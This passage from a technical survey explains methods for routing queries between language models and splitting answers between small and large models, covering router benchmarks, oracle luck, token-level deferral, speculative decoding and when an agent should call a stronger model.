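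- **Training confidence instead.** *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) favours a reward like RLCR's, but with more weight on correctness than on the confidence penalty. RLCR's expected reward of p² suggests why: it is almost flat near zero, so a model that nearly always fails on a question gains little from a small improvement.

Training a model to abstain fixes the penalty for a wrong answer in advance, whereas a threshold on stated confidence can be adjusted after training. *Honesty over Accuracy* tried to make trained abstention adjustable by training one model on several penalties and stating the penalty in each prompt. That model's abstention rate varied by only 8 points across penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. But at nonzero penalties, the separate models scored higher than an RLCR-style model with a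 confidence threshold, so training for a single penalty may be better when the penalty is known and stable.

### Where no program can check the answer

All these rewards need an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Luo and colleagues used exact matching for HotPotQA and, for maths, a program that recognises equivalent expressions. For other factual questions, they used a language model as a judge in the evaluation. On four datasets, RLSR's lead over RLCR in AURC was 0.04 with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge but only 0.01 with gpt-oss-20b. A training reward from an unreliable judge would teach the model to predict the judge's mistakes as well as its own.

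Luo and colleagues say their method does not currently cover open-ended writing or conversations with several turns. Using the RLCR formula to reward essays would penalise variation in their quality. If c were a quality score between 0 and 1, instead of a mark for right or wrong, the expected reward would be the average quality minus the variance in quality. A model whose essays always scored 0.6 would earn 0.60. A model whose essays scored 0.3 or 1.0 with equal probability would have a higher average quality, 0.65, but would earn only 0.53. Training would therefore favour the model with consistently mediocre essays, even if the operator cared only about average quality.

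## How well can a router choose a model before seeing an answer?

A router has to predict from the query alone how likely each of several models is to answer correctly. It learns to do this from the models' results on earlier queries. A model that states its own confidence has the advantage of having already attempted the question.

### Training a router

Most routers follow the same recipe:

1. Run every candidate model on a set of training queries, and record each model's score and price.
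2. Turn each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder model produces so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. Train a predictor that estimates each model's score from the embedding.
4. For a new query, subtract a charge for cost from each predicted score and call the model with the highest result.

For the last step, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, use

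$$U_m = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{p}_m - \lambda\, c_m,$$

where $\hat{p}_m$ is the predicted score of model m and $c_m$ is its price as a fraction of the most expensive model's. The operator sets λ between 0, which ignores cost, and 1, which ignores quality. In this invented example, each of three models wins at a different setting:

| Model | Predicted score | Relative price | U at λ = 0 | U at λ = 0.2 | U at λ = 0.7 |
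|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.90 | 1.00 | **0.90** | 0.52 | −0.43 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 | **0.64** | 0.12 |
| Small | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.47 | **0.15** |

Choosing a model before seeing an answer is a form of two-stage deferral, and the consistency theory described earlier covers losses for it. In practice, routers differ mainly in the predictor they use.

A nearest-neighbour router needs almost no training. It finds the training queries most similar to the new one and averages each model's scores on them. If model A got 80 of the 100 nearest queries right and model B got 65, the router predicts scores of 0.80 and 0.65. A variant called Avengers sorts the training queries into 64 clusters and looks up which model did best in the new query's cluster.

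A classifier router is a network trained to predict each model's probability of answering a query correctly. Training it to pick one "best" model works less well in principle, because several models often answer the same query correctly, and the choice of which to label "best" is then arbitrary.

Other routers, such as RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024), learn from preferences between two models' answers. RouteLLM estimates how likely the stronger model's answer is to be preferred and calls that model when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Preference data suits open-ended requests, which have no correct answer to check against.

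An earlier system, FrugalGPT (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023), is a cascade rather than a router. It calls models in order of price and stops or continues based on a trained scorer's rating of each answer.

### Ten methods on the same data

Papers that propose routers usually test them on different models and datasets, so their results are hard to compare. In January 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, put ten methods through a common test with 33 models and 21 datasets. They collected 391,645 scored answers, at a cost of about $2,770 in API fees and 1,000 hours of GPU time. The methods trained on 70% of the queries and chose models for the other 30%. These are average accuracies over datasets:

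| How the system picks a model | 20 small models, 15 datasets | 13 large models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best single model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The figures 68.0, 71.9 and 91.6 also appear in later work, including Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb's *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026). They are correct, but they are for models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best router beats the best single model by 3.9 points among these small models, but by only 2.6 points among large models, where the best single model is GPT-5.

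Four of the five routers tested on small models scored between 70.3% and 71.9%, and the fifth, RouterDC, scored 61.3%, well below the best single model. The best of the five, Avengers, trains no neural network. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter encoder with a 23-million-parameter one lowered the scores of the three routers tested this way by 0.3 to 2.2 points.

A table assigning one model to each dataset would have beaten all of the routers. The table relies on hindsight, but it suggests that routers mostly learn to distinguish types of task, such as maths and coding, and learn much less about individual queries.

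RouteLLM's results with large models fit this reading. It chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, scored 67.7%, and cost 11% less than GPT-5. Nearly all of its gain over GPT-5 came from two datasets, one of short factual questions and one of open-ended requests. On the other eight, it scored within about half a point of GPT-5.

The savings can still be worthwhile. Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that takes account of cost, matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money.

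### The routing plateau

Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on five benchmarks in a larger study, first released in June 2026. The top five differed by an average of only 0.22 points, and none of the testable differences among them was statistically significant. Plain nearest-neighbour routing was in the top three on every benchmark. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

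Two of the routers could pick different models on as many as 70% of queries and still have nearly equal accuracy, because the queries that only one of them got right were split about evenly between the two.

These routers all favor models that are strong overall, which fails on queries that only a few models get right. On Nine-by-30k, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues built with nine models, queries that at most three models answer correctly make up 14% of the total but account for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

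One possible explanation is poor training. Lu and colleagues therefore expanded the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 queries, used an encoder three times as large, and fine-tuned the whole encoder instead of only the predictor on top. These are the average gains over eight routers:

| Change | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.42 |
| More data | 0.47 |
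| More data and full fine-tuning | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

The average rose to 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing with the same data and the larger encoder, but no fine-tuning, also reached 69.4%. So the extra training helped but did not give the more elaborate routers an advantage over looking up similar queries.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the query alone may not contain enough information to choose the best model. Their experiments can't prove this, since a better predictor might use information in the query that the tested ones missed. It may also be unfair to judge routers against the oracle.

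### How much of the gap is luck?

Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a query correctly. A router that chooses before seeing an answer will be right half the time, whichever model it picks. The usual oracle uses one recorded answer from each model and counts the query as solved if either is correct, which happens 75% of the time. The 25-point gap is due entirely to chance, so no such router could close any of it.

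More models make the problem worse. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that are each right 10% of the time. The best possible router scores 10% and the oracle scores 65%. In general, if model m is right with probability $p_m$ on a query and the runs are independent, the two values are

$$\text{best router} = \max_m p_m, \qquad \text{oracle} = 1 - \prod_m (1-p_m).$$

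Chen measured the difference with 11 open models and 30 runs per question. The oracle's excess was 0.4 points on GSM8K (school maths problems), 3.5 on MATH-500 (harder maths problems), and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). The sampling temperature was only 0.2, which keeps answers fairly consistent, so the excess could be larger at higher temperatures.

Averaging several runs before picking the best model reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the maximum still favours models that happened to do well. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks and estimated what would remain with unlimited runs:

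| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model for each benchmark | 82.4% |
| Best possible router, corrected for luck | 88.8% |
| Best possible router, from ten-run averages | 89.4% |
| Any model right in one run | 91.7% |

The bottom row corresponds to the usual oracle. It leads the best single model by 9.3 points, of which about 6.4 reflect real differences between models and 2.9, almost a third, come from luck. The correction is uncertain, since Fowler and colleagues found that the error follows a predictable pattern only with about 50 runs or more.

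Lu and colleagues found a smaller effect. They ran each of their nine models ten times on the test queries and counted a model as right on a query if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left 93% of its lead over the best router. But majority labels can still overstate an oracle's accuracy. If the best model for a query is right in six runs out of ten, it is counted as always right, while a router that picks it will be right 60% of the time.

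Repeated runs also can't reveal a lucky guess if the model makes the same guess every time. In LLMRouterBench, the best small model got 59.3% of GPQA questions right and the oracle got 97.0%. With four options per question, if 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. Real models know some of the answers and don't guess independently, but the oracle's score is still poor evidence that the right specialist was available for almost every question.

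Shihab and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness on its multiple-choice tests. They used eight small models without random sampling, so luck between runs played no part:

| Test | Best single model | Best router's gain (points) | Oracle's lead (points) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 1.4 | 9.7 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 2.6 | 28.0 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 1.5 | 20.0 | 7.5% |
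| MMLU | 60.7% | 2.3 | 30.7 | 7.6% |

Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so the routers' gains amount to three to eight questions. After allowing for the number of models and routers they tried, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that the best single model was as good as any router in their main comparison. They could rule out a zero lead for the oracle on all four tests. They also stress that a router's failure limits only what that kind of router can extract from the prompt, not how much information the prompt contains.

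### How much is task type?

An operator may not need a learned router to get the easy part of the gain. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 recent models 294 questions of seven types, including maths, coding and tool use, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran each model on each question twice with identical settings and no deliberate randomness, yet 5.37% of the scores changed. To limit the effect of luck, Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times.

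Under this rule, the best single model got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274, a difference of 29. Assigning one fixed model to each task type recovered 21 of those 29, and also choosing by language recovered two more. That left six for a router that looks at individual queries to recover. A version of the table that broke near-ties by price got 262 questions right for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

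However, Lee used the same questions to choose the table and to score it. Picking the best of 14 models on only 42 questions per task type favors models that got lucky, as the oracle does, so the table would probably do worse on new questions.

The share is also much lower in LLMRouterBench, where choosing the best model for each dataset covers only 22% of the oracle's lead with small models and 16% with large ones. Fowler and colleagues' 6.4 points are in addition to what choosing the best model for each benchmark achieves. Scoring probably explains part of the disagreement, because LLMRouterBench counts one-off successes that Lee's rule discards. The choice of tasks also matters. Seven of the eight questions that Lee's task-type table missed were coding problems, so a router might improve on such a table by more if the workload included more coding.

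### What the cheap model's answer adds

A cascade can use information that no router has. If 100 queries look alike to a router, it can only choose at random which ones to send to the large model. When the small model gets 60 of them right, and the large model gets those 60 and another 30, sending 40 to the large model gives 72 right answers on average.

Now suppose the small model answers first, and a confidence check flags 30 of its 40 errors and 10 of its 60 right answers. The cascade also sends 40 queries to the large model, but it gets about 82.5 right. If the large model costs ten times as much as the small one, the cascade costs 500 units. To do as well, the router would have to send 75 queries to the large model, which would cost 775 units. But if the large model cost only twice as much as the small one, the router would be slightly cheaper, at 175 units against 180. Running the small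 model first is therefore the cheaper way to reach the same accuracy when the price gap is wide and the check is accurate.

In Fowler and colleagues' study, the best possible router is limited to 88.8% because it must choose a model before seeing any answers. A perfect judge that saw one answer from every model could score 91.7% by picking answers that happened to be correct on that run, though it would need to run all 21 models.

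Real judges can be too inaccurate to beat random routing. In LLMRouterBench, FrugalGPT scored only 59.7% when choosing between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B. RouteLLM chose between the same two models but cost about twice as much, so their scores alone are not a fair comparison. For the same cost as FrugalGPT, sending a random 44% of queries to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would have scored about 60.2%. FrugalGPT's scorer accepted too many of Qwen's answers to coding and science questions, on which GPT-5 was more than 20 points better.

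In Shihab and colleagues' tests, a verifier that read all eight models' answers scored 89.3% on ARC-Challenge, against 88.7% for the best router, but it did not beat the best router on the other tests. The cascades with well-chosen confidence scores described earlier did better, so the benefit of a first answer depends heavily on how well the system can judge it.

### Routers in products

Li and colleagues also tested a commercial router, the automatic mode of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. On the nine datasets it could run, the router scored 49.7% and cost about 23% less than GPT-5 alone, which scored 65.6% and was one of the models the router could choose. The test used OpenRouter's December 2025 pool of models, which customers could not change, so the result is weak evidence of how the same routing method would do with other models.

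Cloudflare's Auto Router, described earlier, considers a request's stakes as well as its complexity. Complexity is the kind of broad signal that the routers in these studies already use, while stakes concern how much damage a mistake would do, rather than how likely one is. Suppose a large model is 5 percentage points more likely to be right and costs 10 cents more. If an error does $1 of damage, calling the large model prevents 5 cents of expected harm, which is less than the extra cost. The call is worth making if an error does $10 of damage, because it then prevents 50 cents of expected harm.

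The accuracy averages in LLMRouterBench and *The Routing Plateau* weight all errors on a dataset equally, so they would not show this benefit. A customer could look for it by weighting serious mistakes more heavily on a sample of its own traffic, then comparing the router with one fixed model and with one model per task type.

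## Can two models share the writing of one answer?

Routers and ordinary cascades give the whole answer to one model, even if only a few words are hard. Suppose a small model uses 1 unit of computation per token and a large one uses 10, and a 200-token solution contains ten tokens that the small model would get wrong. Deferring the whole answer uses 200 units for the small model's discarded attempt and 2,000 for the large model's answer. If the large model could write only the ten hard tokens, the total would be 200 + 100 = 300 units, not counting the work of switching between models.

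Hard tokens seem to be rare. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 2,094 answers by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family predict each next token. The two models differed on 10.8% of 7.6 million tokens. For each difference, the large model continued both versions to the end of the sentence, and a third model judged whether the reasoning had changed or only the wording, as when "let us" replaces "let's". The reasoning changed at only 4.9% of all tokens, ranging from 2.8% in maths to 9.7% in question answering. These few tokens matter because the rest of the answer builds on them. On AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the small model alone solved 12% of problems and the large one 57%.

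*Fast and Slow Generating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with other models. The pair could usually reproduce the larger model's text with that model supplying fewer than 20% of the tokens, and its corrections were most frequent near the start of an answer.

### The loss for one token and for a handover

*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* adapts the deferral loss to single tokens. Let $e_j$ be the small model's error at position j and $c_j$ the cost of calling the expert there, which can include the expert's own error. As before, the rule $r_j$ is 0 to keep and 1 to defer, so the loss at that position is

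$$L_j = e_j\,\mathbb{1}[r_j=0] + c_j\,\mathbb{1}[r_j=1],$$

and the loss for the whole text is the average over positions. The rule sees the query and all the text so far, whichever model wrote it. The small model also sees the expert's tokens, so one early correction can prevent later errors.

Some experts can't supply a single token but can finish what another system has started. For them, the paper defines a one-time handover. The rule looks at the query x and picks the position from which the expert takes over:

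$$L = \sum_{j} (E_j + c_j)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=j],$$

where $E_j$ is the error of the finished output if the handover happens at position j, and $c_j$ is the cost of having the expert complete it. Each possible handover point acts like a separate expert, so surrogate losses for several experts carry over.

In this invented example, the output is a 20-token summary and each token from the expert costs 0.01:

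| Expert takes over at | Error of finished summary | Cost of expert | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (the whole answer) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Token 6 | 0.52 | 0.15 | **0.67** |
| Token 11 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Never | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

The experiments covered two tasks. In one, T5-small wrote news summaries of up to 20 tokens with T5-base as the expert. In the other, a neural network planned the shortest round trip through 50 cities, and Gurobi, an optimisation program, could complete a partial route. The table shows the improvement over random deferral in the area under the deferral curve:

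| Deferral rule | Summaries | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for whole answers | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| One-time handover, best confidence rule | −1.5% | −4.4% |
| One-time handover, trained rule | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Token by token, best confidence threshold | 5.5% | Not possible |
| Token by token, trained rule | 7.6% | Not possible |

On summaries, most of the gain came from deferring single tokens, since even a plain threshold did far better than any whole-answer rule. Training the rule added about two more points. The one-time result for summaries is too noisy to count as an improvement, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points over five runs of 100 articles. The training signal was also crude, because a token counted as correct only if it appeared somewhere in the reference summary, so a good synonym counted as an error.

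### Learning who should write each token

An earlier method, Co-LLM, needs no labels that say when to defer. Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, treat the choice of model at each token as a hidden variable, meaning one that affects the text but that the training data do not record. If $d_t$ is the probability of deferring at position t, the pair gives the reference token $y_t$ the probability

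$$P(y_t) = (1-d_t)\,P_S(y_t) + d_t\,P_L(y_t),$$

where $P_S$ and $P_L$ are the small and large models' probabilities given the preceding text. Training maximises the likelihood of the reference text under this formula. Suppose the small model gives the right token 0.1 and the large one gives it 0.8. With $d_t$ at 0.2, the pair's probability is 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24. Raising $d_t$ to 0.9 lifts it to 0.73, so training moves $d_t$ up. Where the small model is the better predictor, training moves $d_t$ down.

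Training adjusts the small model and a simple classifier that computes $d_t$. The large model stays fixed and only has to supply its probability for each reference token. Shen and colleagues start the classifier from rough labels, which say to defer where only the large model's top choice is right, and then let training revise them. Keeping the rough labels fixed instead gave lower accuracy on both maths tests:

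| System | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned | 34.5% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2 70B, not fine-tuned | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Both, with fixed labels | 40.0% | 12.3% |
| Both, with Co-LLM | 45.0% | 15.1% |
| Llama-2 70B, fine-tuned | 52.5% | 11.7% |

The 70B model that helped had not been fine-tuned and did badly alone. The small model had learned how to lay out a solution, and the large one filled in parts that needed more knowledge or calculation. When asked for $a^3 \cdot a^2$ with a = 5, a fine-tuned 7B model alone answered 125, but with a maths model writing 40% of the tokens, the pair reached the correct 3,125. The maths model alone produced nothing useful because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The GSM8K test had only 200 questions, so the five-point gain over fixed labels amounts to ten questions.

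Co-LLM's likelihood has no penalty for using the large model. After training, the operator sets how often the system defers by choosing a threshold on $d_t$, and the best threshold varies by task. The likelihood of each token is also computed with the reference text before it, but in use one bad token can spoil the rest of the answer. Shen and colleagues show a generated recipe that degenerates into repeated lines after such an error, which the system cannot go back and fix.

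Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CITER*, train a token router with reinforcement learning to account for these later effects. The aim is a correct final answer at low cost. Finishing an answer from every token would take too long, so they label most tokens with a shortcut:

1. If the small model's next token matches the reference, the label favours the small model.
2. If only the large model's token matches, the label favours the large model.
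3. If neither matches, the small model writes its token and the pair finishes the answer under the current router. A correct final answer favours the small model, and a wrong one favours the large model.

The router trains on these labels, and the process repeats with the improved router; two rounds were enough. Since one of the models predicts 80% to 90% of tokens correctly, final results decide the labels for only the remaining 10% to 20%. Even so, the full method cost up to 42% less at the same accuracy than a version that always chose the small model in the third case.

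With Qwen2 models of 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, CITER required the hardware to move up to 27% less data per question than Co-LLM did at equal accuracy on five sets of questions. This figure is the largest gap between the curves of accuracy against data moved, not an average.

CITER's second case sends a token to the large model even if the small model's version is a harmless rewording. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that this uses the large model inefficiently. Their router, R2R, defers only where it predicts a real change in the reasoning, and it reached 55% accuracy on AIME with the large model writing 12.4% of tokens. When they trained the same router to defer wherever the two models' tokens differed, accuracy fell to 40%, with the large model writing 14.4% of tokens.

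### When the large model's token doesn't help

A method that decides when to call the large model must also decide which token to take from it. Co-LLM, CITER and R2R use the token the large model would write. But the large model may skip a derivation step that the small model needs written out to continue.

*Select to Think* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the large model to choosing among the small model's suggestions. The study paired Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and intervened at roughly the 1% of tokens where the models' probabilities differed most. At those tokens, the small model proposed eight candidates and the large model picked the one it gave the highest probability. The large model's most probable token was among the eight in 95% of cases, although it was the small model's top choice in only 30%.

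Average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 36.9% for the small model alone to 55.8%. Letting the large model write the token freely at the same points gave 55.7%, so the restriction made almost no difference to accuracy. It mainly helps in training, because a choice among eight candidates is easier to imitate than probabilities for a whole vocabulary. Ye and colleagues trained the small model to make the choice itself, and it scored 45.8% without calling the large model, compared with 43.7% for a majority vote over eight complete answers.

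Select to Think still ranks candidates by the large model's preference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureBridge*, rank them by how well the small model can carry on:

1. In training, the large model completes a maths problem from the point where the small model is unsure. The method keeps the solution only if its final answer is correct.
2. Both models propose eight candidates for the next token, which gives about 13 different ones.
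3. The small model reads each candidate followed by the same next 64 tokens of the correct solution. The candidate's score is the average log-probability that the small model gives to those 64 tokens.
4. A lightweight version of the small model learns to predict these scores from the text so far and the candidate alone.

In use, the small model asks for help when its token entropy is very high, at most eight times per problem. The trained scorer picks one token from the joint list, and the small model continues. The helper in these tests was Qwen3-32B, and the figures are averages over five maths tests:

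| Method | With Qwen3-1.7B | With Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 37.3% | 22.4% |
| Large model writes everything after the first request | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| Select to Think | 49.1% | 36.5% |
| FutureBridge | 50.4% | 43.6% |

FutureBridge's lead is small with the 1.7B model and large with the weaker one, which fits the idea that weaker models need more suitable help. In a more direct test, which kept the joint candidate list but ranked it by the large model's probabilities, the 1.7B model's average fell to 47.2%. Li and colleagues also had the small model finish the solution from each candidate. The large model's probabilities ranked the better of two candidates first 61.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for FutureBridge.

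Surprisingly, an average of 4.8 tokens from the large model helped more than letting it write the rest of the solution. The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may have cut off some of the large model's longer solutions. The method also depends on solutions with checkable answers. When Li and colleagues trained it on solutions they had not checked, the average score fell by 2.2 points.

### Speculative decoding and speculative cascades

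Speculative decoding also alternates between two models, but its purpose is to speed up the large model without changing what it writes. It works in rounds:

1. The small model drafts a few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one parallel run, which gives its own probabilities at each position.
3. Going from left to right, the system accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where q is the small model's probability for that token and p is the large model's.
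4. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p − q) over the vocabulary and discards the rest of the draft.

An invented example with three possible tokens shows why the output keeps the large model's probabilities:

| Token | Small model (q) | Large model (p) | From accepted drafts | From replacements | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
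| quick | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| rapid | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The method saves time because checking several tokens in parallel is much faster than writing them one by one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports making T5-XXL two to three times faster with identical outputs. But matching the large model exactly means rejecting harmless differences, and the small model can't improve the answer even where it is the better of the two.

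Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, keep the drafting and parallel checking but let the output differ from the large model's. At each position, a deferral rule r chooses whether the output should follow the small model's probabilities (r = 0) or the large model's (r = 1). If it follows the small model's, the system never rejects the draft. If it follows the large model's, the chance of a rejection is

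$$D = \sum_v \max(0,\, p_v - q_v),$$

which is 0.2 in the example. A rejection wastes the rest of the draft, so Narasimhan and colleagues make the fee for deferring proportional to D:

$$L = (1-r)\,\ell_S + r\,(\ell_L + \alpha D),$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_L$ are the models' expected losses on the next token and α sets the price of a rejection. The practical rule compares confidence instead, and defers if the large model's top probability exceeds the small model's by more than αD. In the example, the top probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the system keeps "fast" whenever the small model drafts it. An ordinary cascade can't use such a rule, but a speculative cascade runs the large model on every draft anyway.

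In one set of tests, T5-small drafted for T5-XL, which has about 40 times as many parameters. The table shows how many times faster each method was than T5-XL alone at the same quality. Values below 1 mean that the method was slower.

| Method | Translation | XSum summaries | CNN/DailyMail summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer cascade, confidence threshold | 2.46 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Token cascade, confidence threshold | 1.46 | 0.82 | 1.51 |
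| Speculative decoding with looser acceptance | 2.17 | 1.28 | 2.07 |
| Speculative cascade, confidence threshold | 2.01 | 1.28 | 1.97 |
| Speculative cascade, rule with αD | 2.61 | 1.34 | 2.21 |

The second and fourth rows both use a threshold on the small model's confidence, so the difference between them comes mainly from drafting and checking in parallel. Replacing the threshold with the better rule gave a further gain, large for translation and small for XSum. On translation, even the simplest cascade, which defers whole answers, came close to the best method.

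The rule with αD works only if both models' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. It was less effective with Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters. A better rule for these models accepted a drafted token if the large model's probability for it was close enough to the probability of the large model's top choice. On seven of eight benchmarks, this rule matched the 27B model's quality with fewer rejections, and it often exceeded that quality.

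Su, Zhang and He (2025), in *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding*, instead change the output by rejecting some tokens on which the models agree. If both models' predictions have high entropy and share at least four of their top five candidates, the system rules out the drafted token and takes another from the large model. With Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the pair averaged 52.9% accuracy on six reasoning tests and wrote 17.1 tokens per second, against 49.4% and 14.1 for the large model alone. Part of the accuracy gain may be noise, because ordinary speculative decoding should have reproduced the large model's answers in this test but scored 3.5 points higher than the large model on one set of science questions. Fu and colleagues saw similar mismatches in very long outputs and suspect accumulated rounding errors.

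### Do fewer large-model tokens mean less time?

Sharing one answer takes memory and time that a token count doesn't measure. Both models must stay in memory. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B alone needed 8.6 gigabytes, and FutureBridge needed 78.1. The large model could stay on a server while the small one runs on a phone, but then every switch would require a trip over the network. R2R's AIME solutions average 18,400 tokens, and if 12.4% of these each required a trip, that would be about 2,300 trips. At 50 milliseconds each, the trips alone would take almost two minutes.

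Each model also has to process the text that the other has written. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token, but the two models have separate caches. CITER preserves both caches, so a model that takes over again only has to process the tokens it missed. R2R has the large model process the missing tokens in parallel, which is much faster than writing them.

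The vocabularies usually have to match too. If one model treats "Canberra" as one token and the other splits it into "Can" and "berra", their next-token probabilities don't refer to the same choices. FutureBridge requires a shared tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A one-time handover can avoid the problem by passing plain text. Many of these methods also need the large model's token probabilities, which some paid interfaces don't provide.

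Timings show how much these costs matter. Fu and colleagues measured the following on AIME, with one problem running at a time:

| System | Tokens per problem | Seconds per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model alone | 28,200 | 199 | 12% |
| 32B model alone | 15,200 | 498 | 57% |
| 32B model with EAGLE-2, a form of speculative decoding | 17,400 | 244 | 57% in theory |
| R2R | 18,400 | 218 | 55% |

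R2R was 2.3 times faster per problem than the large model. The paper's headline figure of 2.8 is for tokens per second, but R2R also wrote more tokens. R2R took only slightly longer than the small model, whose solutions were much longer. But EAGLE-2 was nearly as fast and in theory loses no accuracy, so most of the time saving was possible without changing the output.

Select to Think took longer than the large model alone. On MATH, the small model took 9.3 seconds per problem, the large one 31.9 and the pair 40.5, even though the large model intervened on only about 1% of tokens. The likely reason is that the trigger compares both models' probabilities, so the large model has to run at every token. Consistent with this, the pair's time is almost exactly the sum of the two models' times for a text of that length. The version that had learned to choose by itself took 10.2 seconds.

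FutureBridge avoids this by using only the small model's entropy to decide when to ask the large model. It still took 3.3 times as long as the small model alone. It called the large model an average of 4.8 times per solution, for one token each time, and each call added about half the time the small model takes for a whole solution. Li and colleagues don't report how long the large model takes alone, but in Ye and colleagues' tests on MATH, a model of the same size took 3.4 times as long as its small partner. At that ratio, FutureBridge would save almost no time over using the large model alone.

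Two models that share an answer can save time without saving computation. Fu and colleagues report that R2R uses an average of 5.5 billion parameters per token on AIME, but this average includes the large model only for the tokens it writes, not for those it processes to catch up. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the last of the ten hard tokens is the 190th. By then the large model has processed all 190 tokens at about 10 units each, so the pair uses about 2,100 units instead of 300, slightly more than the 2,000 that the large model would use alone. A single user may still get the answer sooner, because the large model does most of this work in parallel, but on a busy server the work takes capacity away from other requests.

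## When should an agent ask a stronger model for help during a task?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a test. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. A cheap agent can call a stronger model at any step, so the operator has to decide both whether and when it should defer.

Timing matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If each of 30 steps goes right 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds only about 55% of the time. Some mistakes can be fixed, but asking early helps because the stronger model has more work to undo the longer the agent builds on a mistake. However, the evidence that the agent needs help is weakest at the start, since signs such as failed tests and repeated searches appear only as the work proceeds. Asking early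 also wastes money if the agent would have succeeded alone.

### Asking as a stopping problem

In a stopping problem, someone chooses when to end a process, and waiting provides information but also has a downside. Suppose an agent fixes software bugs in two stages. It picks the right approach 60% of the time and then always succeeds. With the wrong approach, it can succeed only by handing the task to a stronger model. A success scores 1, and each call to the stronger model subtracts 0.15. The stronger model succeeds 90% of the time from a clean start, 80% after the first stage and 50% after the second. After the first stage, the agent runs a test that fails for 80% of wrong approaches and 10% of right ones. After the second, the agent knows whether its approach was right.

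| When the agent calls the stronger model | Tasks with a call | Success rate | Value minus cost of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 60.0% | 0.600 |
| Always at the start | 100% | 90.0% | 0.750 |
| After stage 1, if the test fails | 38% | 84.4% | 0.787 |
| After stage 2, if the approach was wrong | 40% | 80.0% | 0.740 |
| After stage 1 if the test fails, otherwise after stage 2 if the approach was wrong | 46% | 88.4% | 0.815 |

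We can find the best plan by working backwards from stage 2. If the approach is wrong, calling for help after stage 2 is worth 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. After a failed test in stage 1, the approach has a 16% chance of being right. The agent should call then, because calling is worth 0.65 and waiting is worth 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.35 = 0.45. After a passed test, continuing is worth 0.92. At the start, waiting is worth 0.815 on average, more than the 0.75 from calling immediately.

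The earlier rule for single decisions is wrong here because it compares calling now with never calling and leaves out the option of calling later. At the start, the stronger model's lead is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, twice the fee, so an agent following the rule would call immediately.

### Updating the chance of success

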